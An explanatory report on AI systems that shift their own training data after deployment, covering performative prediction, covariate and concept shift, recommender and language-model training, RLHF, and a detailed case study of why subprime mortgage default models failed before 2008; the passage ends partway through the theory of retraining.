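# AI systems that shift their own training distribution after deployment

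## Training data, deployment and distribution shift

A machine-learning model is a function whose internal settings a computer adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. A lender, for example, can fit a model to past loans so that it takes in facts about a borrower and returns the probability that the borrower will fail to repay. The lender then uses these predictions to turn some applicants away and charge others more, and applicants find out what raises a score. As a result, next year's loans differ from the ones in the training data. Self-induced shift is a change, caused by a system's own use, in the data that the system or its successors will encounter or learn from. Recommender systems, language models and the reward models that developers use to tune chatbots are all susceptible to it, because each can learn from data that earlier AI systems have affected.

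### The training distribution

Developers draw their examples from some larger population, such as all home loans of a certain type made in certain years. That population, with the relative frequency of each kind of example in it, is the training distribution. Call it $D$. Training is a search for the settings $\theta$ that give the lowest average error,

$$\text{Risk}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\ell(z;\theta)],$$

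where $z$ is a single example and $\ell$ measures how badly the model does on it. If new cases also come from $D$, a low average error on a large test sample is good evidence of low error in use. If they come from somewhere else, the test result is worth much less. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the usual name for this premise, the "closed-world assumption", and an easy way to break it: a car whose traffic-sign detector suits the European market meets a Chinese sign.

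The formula also makes a less obvious assumption, that $D$ does not depend on $\theta$. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that the standard formulation treats the process that generates the data as fixed and unaffected by the model's predictions. This is true enough for rainfall, but it may well be false for what people do after they have seen a prediction. Since 2020, a branch of theory has developed to study cases where it is false.

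### Covariate shift and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs $x$ and outcomes $y$ factors as $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, where $P(x)$ is how common each input is and $P(y \mid x)$ is how often each outcome occurs given that input. Either factor can change. In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. The example below uses invented numbers for a lender who sorts borrowers into three credit-score bands.

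| Credit-score band | Share of borrowers, before | Share of borrowers, after | Default rate, before | Default rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 8% | 8% |
| High | 60% | 30% | 2% | 2% |
| All borrowers | 100% | 100% | 5.6% | 11.0% |

In concept shift the link itself changes, so that the same input now goes with a different outcome.

| Credit-score band | Share of borrowers, before | Share of borrowers, after | Default rate, before | Default rate, after |
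|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 8% | 15% |
| High | 60% | 60% | 2% | 5% |
| All borrowers | 100% | 100% | 5.6% | 11.0% |

The overall default rate ends up at 11.0% in both tables, but the old model forecasts it correctly only under covariate shift. In that case, the model's rate for each band is still right, so it forecasts 11.0% when given the new mix of borrowers. Under concept shift, the same model forecasts 5.6%. It is wrong in every band, and the error is proportionally largest for high-score borrowers, who default at two and a half times the predicted rate. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls concept shift perhaps the most difficult kind to adapt to, because $P(y \mid x)$ is what a supervised model estimates.

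It is also hard to detect early, because a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan went bad. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that when outcomes are late or missing, the common practice is to monitor the data for shifts instead, but detecting a shift this way does not show how it affects the model. A lender who monitored only the inputs would get a warning in the first table, where the model is fine, and no warning in the second.

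Covariate shift is harmless only if the model learned the correct link between inputs and outputs for all the inputs it now meets, and a model trained on few examples of some input has usually learned little about it. Hodge and colleagues mention a vision model that was trained on daytime images and then used at night. When the training data contained no examples of an input at all, the distinction between covariate shift and concept shift becomes less clear. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is then ill-defined, because the training data has no earlier link to compare with the new one.

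### Ordinary drift and self-induced shift

Covariate shift and concept shift describe what changed, but not who or what changed it. Ordinary drift is change that would have happened even if the system had never been deployed. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives a pandemic and a financial crisis as examples. Hodge and colleagues' examples include unexpectedly thick fog and a software module that reads Fahrenheit as Celsius.

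*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) illustrates the contrast with two examples. (This report calls auto-induced distributional shift "self-induced shift".) The first is a system that predicts crashes and is trained on data from the summer. It may do badly when it snows, but the snow would have fallen whether or not the system was deployed, so this is ordinary drift.

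The second system is an alarm that warns drivers of an imminent collision. Suppose that, before it was installed, 300 of every 1,000 cars approaching an obstacle at a certain speed and distance crashed. With the alarm, drivers brake and only 30 crash. The alarm has caused concept shift, because the same speed and distance now lead to a crash less often. Compared with the new records, a predicted risk of 30% looks ten times too high, but only because the alarm works. If an engineer retrained the system on those records without data on when the alarm had sounded, the new version would rate the situation as nearly safe and give no warning, and the crashes would return.

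A partial remedy is to record what the system did and use it as another input. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) suggest something similar for loans. A bank that charges a risky borrower a higher interest rate makes default more likely, and it could account for this by predicting default given the rate. They consider it harder to correct for borrowers who rearrange their finances to suit the model.

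The shift that the collision alarm causes is desirable. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe another desirable shift, in which some US school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then spend money on helping them so that the predictions turn out wrong. Krueger and colleagues accordingly treat self-induced shift as neither good nor bad in itself, and ask whether the change serves the purpose the system was built for.

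A deployed model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it does good or harm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) compares two hospital models. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted so that staff can follow them up, and it loses accuracy when the follow-up prevents a readmission. The other predicts which patients will die. A high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then makes the prediction true, which can raise the model's accuracy.

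Most real shift has both sources. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data at time $t$ as a mixture,

$$D_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,D(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t,$$

in which $D(\theta)$ is the distribution that the deployed model induces, $P_t$ is a distribution that the model does not affect, and $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, sets their proportions. At $\alpha_t = 1$ all change is ordinary drift. At $\alpha_t = 0$ the data depend on the deployed model alone. The formula is useful, but it is tidier than the world, since it assigns the two causes to separate portions of the data. In practice they can work on the same case: on snow a car takes longer to stop, so the same alarm prevents fewer crashes. And the definition of ordinary drift rests on a comparison with a world in which nobody deployed the system. No one observes that world. An estimate of it has to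 come from somewhere, such as a region or a group of users that the system has not reached.

### Two cases at the edge of the definition

A system can change the data it encounters even if nobody ever retrains it. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) holds that a decision which affects outcomes forms a feedback loop only if those outcomes go back into the system in some way, for example as training data. That is right about loops, but self-induced shift is a broader notion because it also covers data the system only encounters in use. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation app that sends the crowd leaving a concert down a fast side road, which soon jams. The app's travel times are wrong that same evening, even if its model never changes again. This is self-induced shift without a feedback loop, and the app's training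 distribution is unchanged. With retraining, the altered data also shape the next version of the system, whose predictions alter the data again.

The data can also change without any change in the world. Pagan and colleagues point out that a lender sees repayment only for the loans it granted, and an employer sees job performance only for the people it hired. A stricter lending model therefore produces a different set of records even if every applicant is as creditworthy as before. This is also self-induced shift, since the next model will learn from those records.

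It is harder when one company's model changes another company's data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of navigation apps, which together shape the commute times that each is trying to predict. Language models are in a similar position. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) found that the documented training sets of well-known models overlap substantially because their developers scrape the same public sources. They argue that as the web fills with generated text, each developer's next model will learn partly from its rivals' output.

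Strictly by the definition, a developer that finds text from a rival's model in its data faces ordinary drift, since the text would be there even if that developer had never released anything. For all developers taken together, the same text is self-induced shift. Both descriptions are correct, but they differ in who could reduce the shift, since a single developer cannot clean the web by withdrawing its own model. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a measure of how far one firm can change the behaviour of the people who use its platform, and finds in a simple theoretical model that the measure is greatest for a monopoly and falls with competition. Even when each firm has little influence, however, their combined effect can be large. Ten small apps that all recommend the same side road will jam it just as one large app would, though each would find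 little trace of its own influence. When many systems draw on one pool of data, it therefore makes sense to assess them together.

### Three kinds of AI system

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products to show each user. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes its core as a function that scores how useful an item would be to a given user in a given context. The training data are mostly logs of behaviour, such as purchases and time spent on a page, because few people leave ratings. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reports that the social network X uses a model based on the company's chatbot Grok to predict each user's reaction to candidate posts from their history of likes, replies, blocks and mutes. *UniFormer* (2026) reports more than 50 billion interaction records a day from one short-video platform. Retraining can be almost continuous.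 According to *TAGR* (2026), the advertising system of the Chinese video company Kuaishou trains on users' reactions as they stream in and regularly deploys the updated model. The logs do not record how users would have reacted to items the system never showed them.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a language model. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that this collection bounds what the model "knows". Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that archives billions of web pages. Most leading developers no longer disclose their data, but the Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the training data for one of its models. The pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens, about 76% of them from Common Crawl. The institute started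 with 252.6 billion web documents. Filtering out spam, pages not in English and other poor material left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The crawl runs to the end of 2024, when the public had already been writing with ChatGPT for two years.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, comes later and shapes how the model answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow instructions; in reinforcement learning a model under improvement is called the policy. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. Finally the policy generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the policy towards answers that score well. *Efficient Reinforcement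 Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard link between scores and choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns the difference in scores into a probability. When the scores are equal, a person is equally likely to prefer either answer, and a two-point lead raises the probability of preferring the higher-scoring answer to about 88%. Lambert explains that RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes imitating good answers and training on tasks whose results a program can check. But the reward model still learns from answers that a particular policy wrote, and the final step is meant to change what the policy writes.

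Recommender systems, language models and reward models can therefore all change the data that they or their successors learn from. Mortgage default models did this before 2008, and failed when lenders changed their behaviour and borrowers with the same recorded features began to default more often. Do these three kinds of system fail in the same way, or does the way each one gets its data lead to a different result?

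## How mortgage default models failed when lenders changed their behaviour

The economist Robert Lucas described this type of failure in 1976, about thirty years before it hit the mortgage market. Economists then advised governments using statistical models fitted to past data. In those data, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, and the models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas objected that the pattern depended on how workers and firms had behaved under the old policy. Once they expected higher inflation, they would build it into wages and prices, and the gain in jobs would disappear.

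The Lucas critique applies to any fitted relation that depends on people's choices. Suppose a forecaster estimates the effect $b$ of some input on some outcome. If people choose differently when the policy $\lambda$ changes, the effect depends on the policy and should be written $b(\lambda)$. An estimate made under the old policy can then be badly wrong under the new one, and collecting more data from the old period won't correct the error.

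A mortgage default model learns only from people who got a loan, so its training data depends on whom lenders approve. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argued that American lenders approved borrowers less carefully once they were selling most of their loans, and that this was a large part of why models fitted to earlier loans failed. They studied subprime mortgages, which are roughly loans to people with a recent mark against their credit record.

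### How selling loans changed who received them

Hard information is what a lender can record and a third party can check. The main examples here are the FICO score, which summarises a person's credit history and nearly always falls between 500 and 800, and the loan-to-value ratio, the loan as a percentage of the home's value. Soft information is what a third party cannot check, such as a loan officer's sense that an applicant may soon lose a job, or a suspicion that the appraiser has inflated the home's value. The economist Jeremy Stein used the distinction in 2002 to explain why managers in large firms stop gathering knowledge they cannot pass on to their superiors.

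Collecting soft information costs money, since someone has to interview the applicant and read the file. Whether it is worth the cost depends on who bears the loss if the borrower defaults. Under securitisation, a lender's loans go into a large pool, and investors buy claims on the repayments. Lenders securitised about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

In an invented example, a hundred people with the same middling credit score apply for the same loan. Eighty are sound borrowers, of whom 5% will default, and twenty are shaky borrowers, of whom 40% will. A loan officer can tell them apart with checks that cost $1,000 per applicant, or $100,000 in total. Each shaky loan costs whoever holds it $20,000 on average. A lender that keeps all its loans avoids $400,000 in losses by rejecting the shaky applicants, so it pays for the checks, and 5% of its borrowers default. If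 it sells a random 30% of its loans, the checks still save it $280,000 in losses. If it sells 85%, they save it only $60,000, which is less than they cost. The lender therefore stops checking, and its default rate rises to 12%, although its borrowers have the same scores as before.

Investors would pay extra for loans that someone had checked, but they cannot verify that the checks were done. A lender could claim to have interviewed the borrowers, take the higher price and skip the work. The price of a loan can therefore depend only on its hard information and its interest rate, so a lender gains nothing from collecting soft information on the loans it sells.

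In a theoretical model by Rajan and colleagues, a lender sees a hard signal about each applicant, decides whether to pay for a soft one, and must sell any given loan with probability $\alpha$. They prove that if $\alpha$ is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which the lender investigates only applicants whose hard signal is mediocre, because the hard signal already settles the best and worst cases. If $\alpha$ is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which it investigates no one. When lenders stop investigating, the default rate should therefore rise among borrowers with mediocre hard signals but hardly change among those with the best.

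In the theoretical model, investors know that lenders have stopped checking borrowers, so they pay less for the loans. The error comes from a forecaster outside the model who applies the old default rates to the new loans without considering how lenders chose the borrowers.

### What interest rates revealed

Nobody outside the lender can observe soft information, so Rajan and colleagues looked for signs of it in interest rates. If loan officers act on what they learn in interviews, borrowers with the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio will often pay different rates. Their rates will be much the same if the officers have stopped asking.

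The study used loans made to first-time buyers between 1997 and 2006, drawn from a commercial database with more than 90% of securitised subprime loans. For each year, a regression measured the share of the variation in interest rates explained by credit score and loan-to-value ratio. This share, the R², rose from 3% in 1997 to 14% in 2000, 32% in 2003 and 50% in 2006. Lenders also charged more similar rates to people with the same score. Below a score of 600, the standard deviation of these rates fell by about 0.15 percentage points a year, about three times as fast as at higher scores.

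The narrowing of interest rates at a given credit score helps to rule out another explanation, that lenders knowingly took on riskier borrowers because selling loans gave them cheaper funds, which can make riskier lending worthwhile. That would also have raised defaults at a given score, but lenders would have charged the riskier borrowers more, so rates at that score would have spread out.

Credit scores may have become more informative as credit agencies built up records on subprime borrowers, and lenders may have relied on them more for that reason. That could explain the rising R², but not why forecasts based on those scores got worse.

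These figures come from the January 2009 draft. The journal version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), keeps the main result but describes the mechanism a little differently. It distinguishes variables that lenders reported to investors from those they did not, and argues that lenders came to set interest rates on the reported ones alone. This claim is broader because it includes checkable facts that a lender might ignore because no investor would see them. The journal version also adds the finding that the interest rate on a loan became a worse predictor of default as securitisation spread. This fits the theory well, since a rate that a loan officer sets after an interview reflects some of what the officer learned, and that information is missing from a rate read off a table of scores.

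### The test of the default model

For the main test, Rajan and colleagues built a default model similar in approach to the one that the rating agency Standard & Poor's used. It is a logit model, which turns a weighted sum of a loan's features into a probability:

$$P(\text{default}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta \cdot X \,+\, L\,\beta_{\text{low}} \cdot X)}}.$$

$X$ contains the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of mortgage and whether the loan has a penalty for early repayment. $L$ is 1 if the borrower gave little or no proof of income and 0 otherwise, so each feature can have a different weight for these "low-documentation" loans. Default means default within 24 months.

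The model's weights were fitted to 267,511 loans made from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35% of subprime loans. The same weights were then used to forecast defaults on loans made from 2001 to 2006, when lenders sold about 70%. In the table below, the forecasts and the share of defaults missed are calculated from the published default rates and errors.

| Year of loan | Actual default rate | Forecast | Mean error, in points | Share of defaults missed |
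|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 16.0% | 12.0% | 4.0 | 25% |
| 2002 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 4.7 | 33% |
| 2003 | 11.9% | 6.9% | 5.0 | 42% |
| 2004 | 13.9% | 6.1% | 7.8 | 56% |
| 2005 | 21.1% | 6.4% | 14.7 | 70% |
| 2006 | 33.2% | 7.7% | 25.5 | 77% |

The forecast was too low in every year, and the share of defaults it missed rose every year. The figure for 2006 if anything understates the model's error, because the data end in May 2008, when some of those loans had not yet had their full 24 months to default.

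Between 2001 and 2004 the forecast default rate halved, while the actual rate fell only from 16.0% to 13.9%. The forecast fell partly because borrowers' average credit score rose from 611 to 639. But the model also takes the interest rate as an input, and a lower rate lowers the forecast. If subprime rates fell because credit became cheaper overall, the model would have forecast fewer defaults even if borrowers were no safer. Some of the error in the early years may come from this rather than from how carefully lenders screened borrowers.

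The pattern of the errors is better evidence for the theory than their size. A credit score 70 points lower was associated with an error about 1 point larger among 2001 loans and nearly 8 points larger among 2006 loans. The theory predicts this because soft information matters most for people with mediocre scores.

If lenders' changed behaviour caused the errors, they should also be smaller for full-documentation loans, because a borrower who hands over payslips and tax returns leaves less for a loan officer to find out. Rajan and colleagues fitted separate models for low- and full-documentation loans, this time refitting them for each new year. For 2002 loans the average error was 2.8 points for both kinds. For 2004 loans it was 5.2 points with low documentation and 3.5 with full documentation, and for 2006 loans it was 20.1 and 9.8. The prediction holds from 2003 onwards but not for 2001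 and 2002, which the study also counts as years of high securitisation. Either the change in lenders' behaviour took time to build up or something else caused the early errors.

The same recorded features came to describe different people partly because applicants chose the loans that suited them. Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida (2015) found that most of the extra risk in low-documentation loans came from people who could have proved their income but chose not to, and that these people were more likely to exaggerate it. A lender that still asked questions might have caught some of them.

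Rajan and colleagues also ran a placebo test, which repeats the exercise in years when the theory predicts no failure. They fitted the model to low-documentation loans from 1997 and 1998 and forecast defaults for 1999, then added 1999 and forecast 2000. The errors were 0.9 and 1.0 points, and neither differed significantly from zero. For full-documentation loans, the error was about zero in 1999 but a statistically significant 1.8 points in 2000, not far below the 2.2 points in 2003. The years when the model worked are therefore less clearly separated from the years when it failed than the low-documentation results suggest, although the errors in 2005 and 2006 were far larger than any in the placebo years.

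### The case for falling house prices

Falling house prices are a rival explanation. An owner who cannot keep up the payments can sell or refinance as long as the house is worth more than the debt. If it is worth less, the owner can do neither, and default may be the best option left. American house prices stopped rising in 2006 and then fell, just as the loans of 2005 and 2006 were coming due.

Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues make the best case for this view in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2009). They fitted a default model to about two million subprime loans from 1999 to 2004 and applied it to about 1.5 million from 2005 and 2006. They counted only defaults in the first twelve months, so their rates are lower than those in the table above. The model forecast a default rate of 4.55% for the later loans, but the actual rate was 9.28%. The later loans were riskier in some recorded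 ways, mainly because people borrowed more against their homes, but not by nearly enough to explain the rise in defaults. On average, loans made in 2006 defaulted at a higher rate than the riskiest category of loans made in 2004.

The two groups therefore agree that loans with the same recorded features began to default more often, but they disagree about which missing variable was responsible. If it was how careful lenders were, the shift came from within the mortgage market, whereas if it was house prices, the shift looks more like ordinary drift, as when a crash predictor trained on summer data is used in snow.

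Gerardi and colleagues split the growth in foreclosures $f$ into two parts,

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{df}{dp} \times \frac{dp}{dt},$$

where $p$ is the level of house prices. The first factor is how strongly foreclosures respond to prices, and the second is how prices move. Investors could have gone wrong on either. To find out which, the researchers read what analysts had written at the time. In August 2005 a large investment bank worked out what would happen to a typical pool of that year's loans if house prices fell 5% over the life of the deal. It put the losses at 17%. Market prices later implied losses of 18.3% on such a pool. The bank understood the danger almost exactly, and gave that scenario a probability of 5%.

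This is strong evidence about what investors believed, but weaker evidence that house prices explain all the defaults. Gerardi and colleagues took a model fitted to 2000–2004 data and gave it the actual path of later house prices. It predicted that 9.3% of 2005 loans would default within three years, compared with 7.9% of 2004 loans. The actual difference between the two years was much larger. They suggest that lenders may have loosened their standards in ways the data do not show, or that the model may have misestimated how foreclosures depend on prices, since the data used to fit it included almost no falling prices. They wrote that no research had managed to distinguish between these explanations.

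The second reason is quite plausible. While prices are rising, foreclosures barely respond to them, because anyone in trouble can sell. The response is steep only in a slump. Trouble is also hard to see in loan records from good years. If a struggling borrower refinances three times and then defaults, the lenders' data show three repaid loans and one default. Massachusetts property records link all four loans to the same owner and cover a slump in the early 1990s, and Gerardi and colleagues argue that a researcher with such records could have measured the response to falling prices better. As far as they could tell, few in the industry used them.

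Yet their data also contain a sign of hidden deterioration. About 16% of the loans had a loan-to-value ratio of exactly 80%, and these defaulted more often than loans just above or below it, although lenders did not charge these buyers a higher rate. The likely reason for the extra defaults is that many of the buyers had taken out a second loan for the rest of the price. Second loans raised the risk of default but did not reliably appear in the data that investors saw, so the recorded ratio could stay at 80%.

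Later work from the same circle blames falling house prices more firmly. In a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Did Weak Lending Standards Really Drive the Crisis?*, Gerardi, Adam Shapiro and Paul Willen conclude from two Massachusetts housing cycles that without the fall in prices there would have been no major foreclosure crisis, whatever lenders had done. They add that the same fall would have caused substantially fewer foreclosures without subprime lending. According to an admiring review, *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster*, Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) argue in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* that people inside and outside the industry expected house prices to rise far more than they did. On that account, lenders were not cheating investors with loans they knew to be bad.

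### How much of the error survives

Rajan and colleagues argue that the timing is evidence against falling house prices as the only explanation. The national house-price index did not fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007. Loans made in 2004 or before were therefore followed by two years of rising prices on average, yet the model still missed more than half of the defaults on 2004 loans. Low- and full-documentation borrowers also lived in largely the same places and faced much the same prices, but the errors were larger for the low-documentation group. That group had higher credit scores and lower recorded loan-to-value ratios on average, so low equity, at least as recorded, does not explain the gap.

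They also gave the model the actual growth in house prices in each loan's state over the following two years, which no forecaster could have known at the time. They combined this with yearly refitting.

| | 2005 loans | 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Actual default rate | 21.1% | 33.2% |
| Error of the model fitted to 1997–2000 loans, in points | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Error with yearly refitting | 8.3 | 15.1 |
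| Error with yearly refitting and future house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Adding future house prices as a model input removed 41% of the remaining error for loans from 2005 and 60% for loans from 2006. Rajan and colleagues put the share that was left at "about half". The input made little difference for loans from 2001 to 2004.

The last row could overstate or understate the amount that careless lending added. State averages hide much steeper price falls in particular cities, and a model fitted mostly to years of rising prices cannot learn the steep part of the curve that worried Gerardi and colleagues. Both problems leave some of the effect of prices in the remaining error. But easy lending may have helped to push prices up and so set up the fall, in which case controlling for prices also removes some of the effect of lending. Gerardi and colleagues take no position on whether lending had this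 effect, and Rajan and colleagues accept that securitisation and house prices may have made each other's effects worse.

The loans of 2003 and 2004 are the best evidence that lenders' behaviour mattered, because house prices had not yet turned. With yearly refitting, the error for 2004 was between 3.5 and 5.2 points, depending on documentation, in a year when 13.9% of loans defaulted. An error of that size is serious but would not have caused a financial crisis. The most reasonable reading is that a change in lending made the default models steadily worse for several years, and that falling house prices then caused most of the losses on the loans of 2005 and 2006, with the heaviest losses where lending had been loosest.

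### Did the models cause the shift?

The models are not necessarily to blame, even if lenders' behaviour is. Loan sales drove lenders to change, and those sales grew for reasons unrelated to the models. A bank must hold capital against the loans it keeps, so selling them lets it lend more. Investors wanted the securities made from these loans, and they had fewer safe long-term assets to buy because the US Treasury issued no 30-year bonds between August 2001 and February 2006. The theory that Rajan and colleagues set out does not involve a statistical default model. In it, lenders stop collecting soft information simply because they sell the loans and the buyers cannot check it.

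Loan sales probably could not have grown so large without default models. An investor who buys a share in thousands of loans needs some way to value them without meeting the borrowers. Rajan and colleagues argue that a liquid market in a complicated security needs a standard valuation model as well as standard terms. Default models provided that standard way to value loans. Buyers used them to decide which recorded facts to pay for, so lenders had little reason to find out facts that the models left out.

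Some firms also exploited gaps in the models and in loan buyers' checks. Whitmore's *Anticipating market model failure* describes how firms that packaged loans raised the average credit score in a pool by including mortgages to recent immigrants. Many of these borrowers had high scores because they had never taken out a loan and so had never missed a payment, and the rating model did not account for the length of a credit history. The lender Ameriquest introduced a loan that required no proof of income if the applicant's score was high enough. Some lenders learned that loan buyers checked only a random sample, so they resubmitted rejected loans in the next batch.

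These practices differ from the mechanism in the theory. A lender who stops interviewing applicants just to save money need not know anything about the rating model, whereas a firm that fills a pool with high scores from short credit histories is responding to the model itself. Nobody has measured how much of the rise in defaults each behaviour caused. Whitmore relies mostly on testimony, interviews and e-mails from after the crash, which are good evidence that gaming took place but don't reliably show how common it was. Whitmore also names a different root cause, fierce competition among lenders and packagers. Ameriquest's lending grew from $4 billion in 2000 to $39 billion in 2003, and its rivals felt they had to match its terms.

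The rating agencies had little reason to update their models as lenders changed their behaviour. Frank Raiter, who had run mortgage ratings at Standard & Poor's, told Congress that the agency had a newer model by 2001 that could use data on individual loans, but did not adopt it because of "budgetary concerns". As Whitmore recounts, the group already had 92% of the market, and a better model would not have brought in more revenue. Rajan and colleagues looked for signs that the agencies had allowed for the change in lenders' behaviour anyway. Other investors take the first losses in each pool, which gives the safest slice a cushion. An agency that expected the old models to fail should have demanded a thicker cushion for the pools where they would fail worst, but the thickness of the cushion was at best weakly related to the size of the models' errors.

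The models were part of a larger system of scoring, rating and selling loans that changed its own data. They let lenders sell loans on hard information alone, and they gave some firms a target. If lenders had used the same models but kept their loans, they would still have had good reason to interview applicants, and the models would probably have stayed more accurate.

### Six marks of the mortgage failure

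Six features of this case can be used to test other cases for self-induced shift. A price crash with no change in lending could have produced some of them, including one-sided errors and late outcomes. But a crash could not explain why people who gain from a good score change their behaviour to get one, so that feature is the most useful for distinguishing self-induced shift from bad luck.

1. Scores drove decisions at scale. Lenders issued daily sheets that set an interest rate for combinations of features such as credit score and loan-to-value ratio, according to Gerardi and colleagues, and by 2006 those two numbers alone accounted for half the variation in subprime rates. Had only a few lenders relied on scores, the pool of borrowers as a whole would have changed little.

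2. Outside parties profited by scoring well and changed their conduct. The lender was paid when it sold the loan, and the price depended on what the buyer could see. If the loan later went bad, the buyer usually bore the loss. Sellers commonly had to take a loan back only if it defaulted within three months.

3. The shift was a concept shift working through something unmeasured. People with the same recorded features became more likely to default because lenders no longer screened them on the rest. Anyone who monitored only the inputs would have seen average credit scores going up.

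4. Errors ran one way and gathered where the unmeasured thing mattered most. The models underpredicted defaults in every year from 2001, and by 2006 they did worst on people with low scores or little proof of income. Errors that go both ways partly cancel out over a large pool of loans. These did not, and so they hit even investors who had spread their money across thousands of borrowers.

5. Outcomes came late. It took two years to learn how many of a year's loans had defaulted within 24 months, and lenders went on lending in the meantime. Standard & Poor's raised its forecast of defaults on loans with no documentation by about 60% in November 2007, when the loans of 2006 were already on investors' books.

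6. Refitting helped only in part. It removed about 40% of the error for 2005 and 2006 loans, and a real lender would have done worse than that. The refitted model for 2005 used loans made up to the end of 2004, but nobody would know the full 24-month record of those loans until the end of 2006. A longer history is no cure either, because it mixes in more loans from the period when lenders still checked. Rajan and colleagues expect a model to recover once enough data from the new period have come in, provided that lenders do not change their behaviour again. Whether they do may depend on the new model, and that is the problem that the formal theory of retraining takes up.

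## Predictions that change what they predict

When a lender refits its default model, borrowers and loan sellers may respond by changing their behaviour again, which would make the refitted model wrong too. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this kind of problem made economic forecasting impossible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, he argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change economic activity, and with it the outcome it was meant to predict.

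Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, replied in 1954. They accepted that a published forecast changes the outcome, and asked whether some forecast could still come true. Let $\hat y$ be a pollster's published forecast of a candidate's vote share, and $R(\hat y)$ the share the candidate gets once voters have read it. The forecast is correct if $R(\hat y) = \hat y$. Suppose some voters like to back a winner, so that $R(\hat y) = 42\% + 0.3\hat y$. If the pollster publishes 50%, the forecast is wrong because the candidate gets 57%, but a published forecast of 60% is correct.

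A correct forecast exists whenever $R$ is continuous, which means that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Vote shares lie between 0 and 1, so the gap $R(\hat y) - \hat y$ is at least zero when the forecast is 0 and at most zero when the forecast is 1. The gap is also continuous, so it must equal zero at some forecast, and that forecast is correct.

This answers Morgenstern only in principle. The pollster needs to know $R$ to find the 60%, and $R$ may not be continuous. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic in which every possible published forecast is wrong. If the forecast puts the chance of a large outbreak above one half, officials order social distancing and there is no outbreak. Otherwise they do nothing and the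 outbreak happens.

### The retraining theorem

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field. A machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, so the published number $\hat y$ gives way to the model's settings $\theta$, and the single outcome gives way to a whole distribution of data. The distribution map $D(\theta)$ is a function that takes in a model's settings and returns the distribution of features and outcomes that follows when someone deploys that model. A model's average error on the data that its own deployment produces is its performative risk:

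$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

A developer who retrains a stable model on its own data gets the same model back.

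Most developers don't look for either kind of model directly. They deploy a model $\theta_t$, collect the resulting data, fit a new model $\theta_{t+1}$ to those data and deploy it. Whether this process converges depends on three numbers.

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data respond to the model. A distribution map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive if, for any two models,

$$W_1\big(D(\theta), D(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert.$$

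$W_1$ is the earth mover's distance. If the two distributions were heaps of sand, it would be the average distance the sand has to travel to turn one heap into the other. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the model has no effect on the data.

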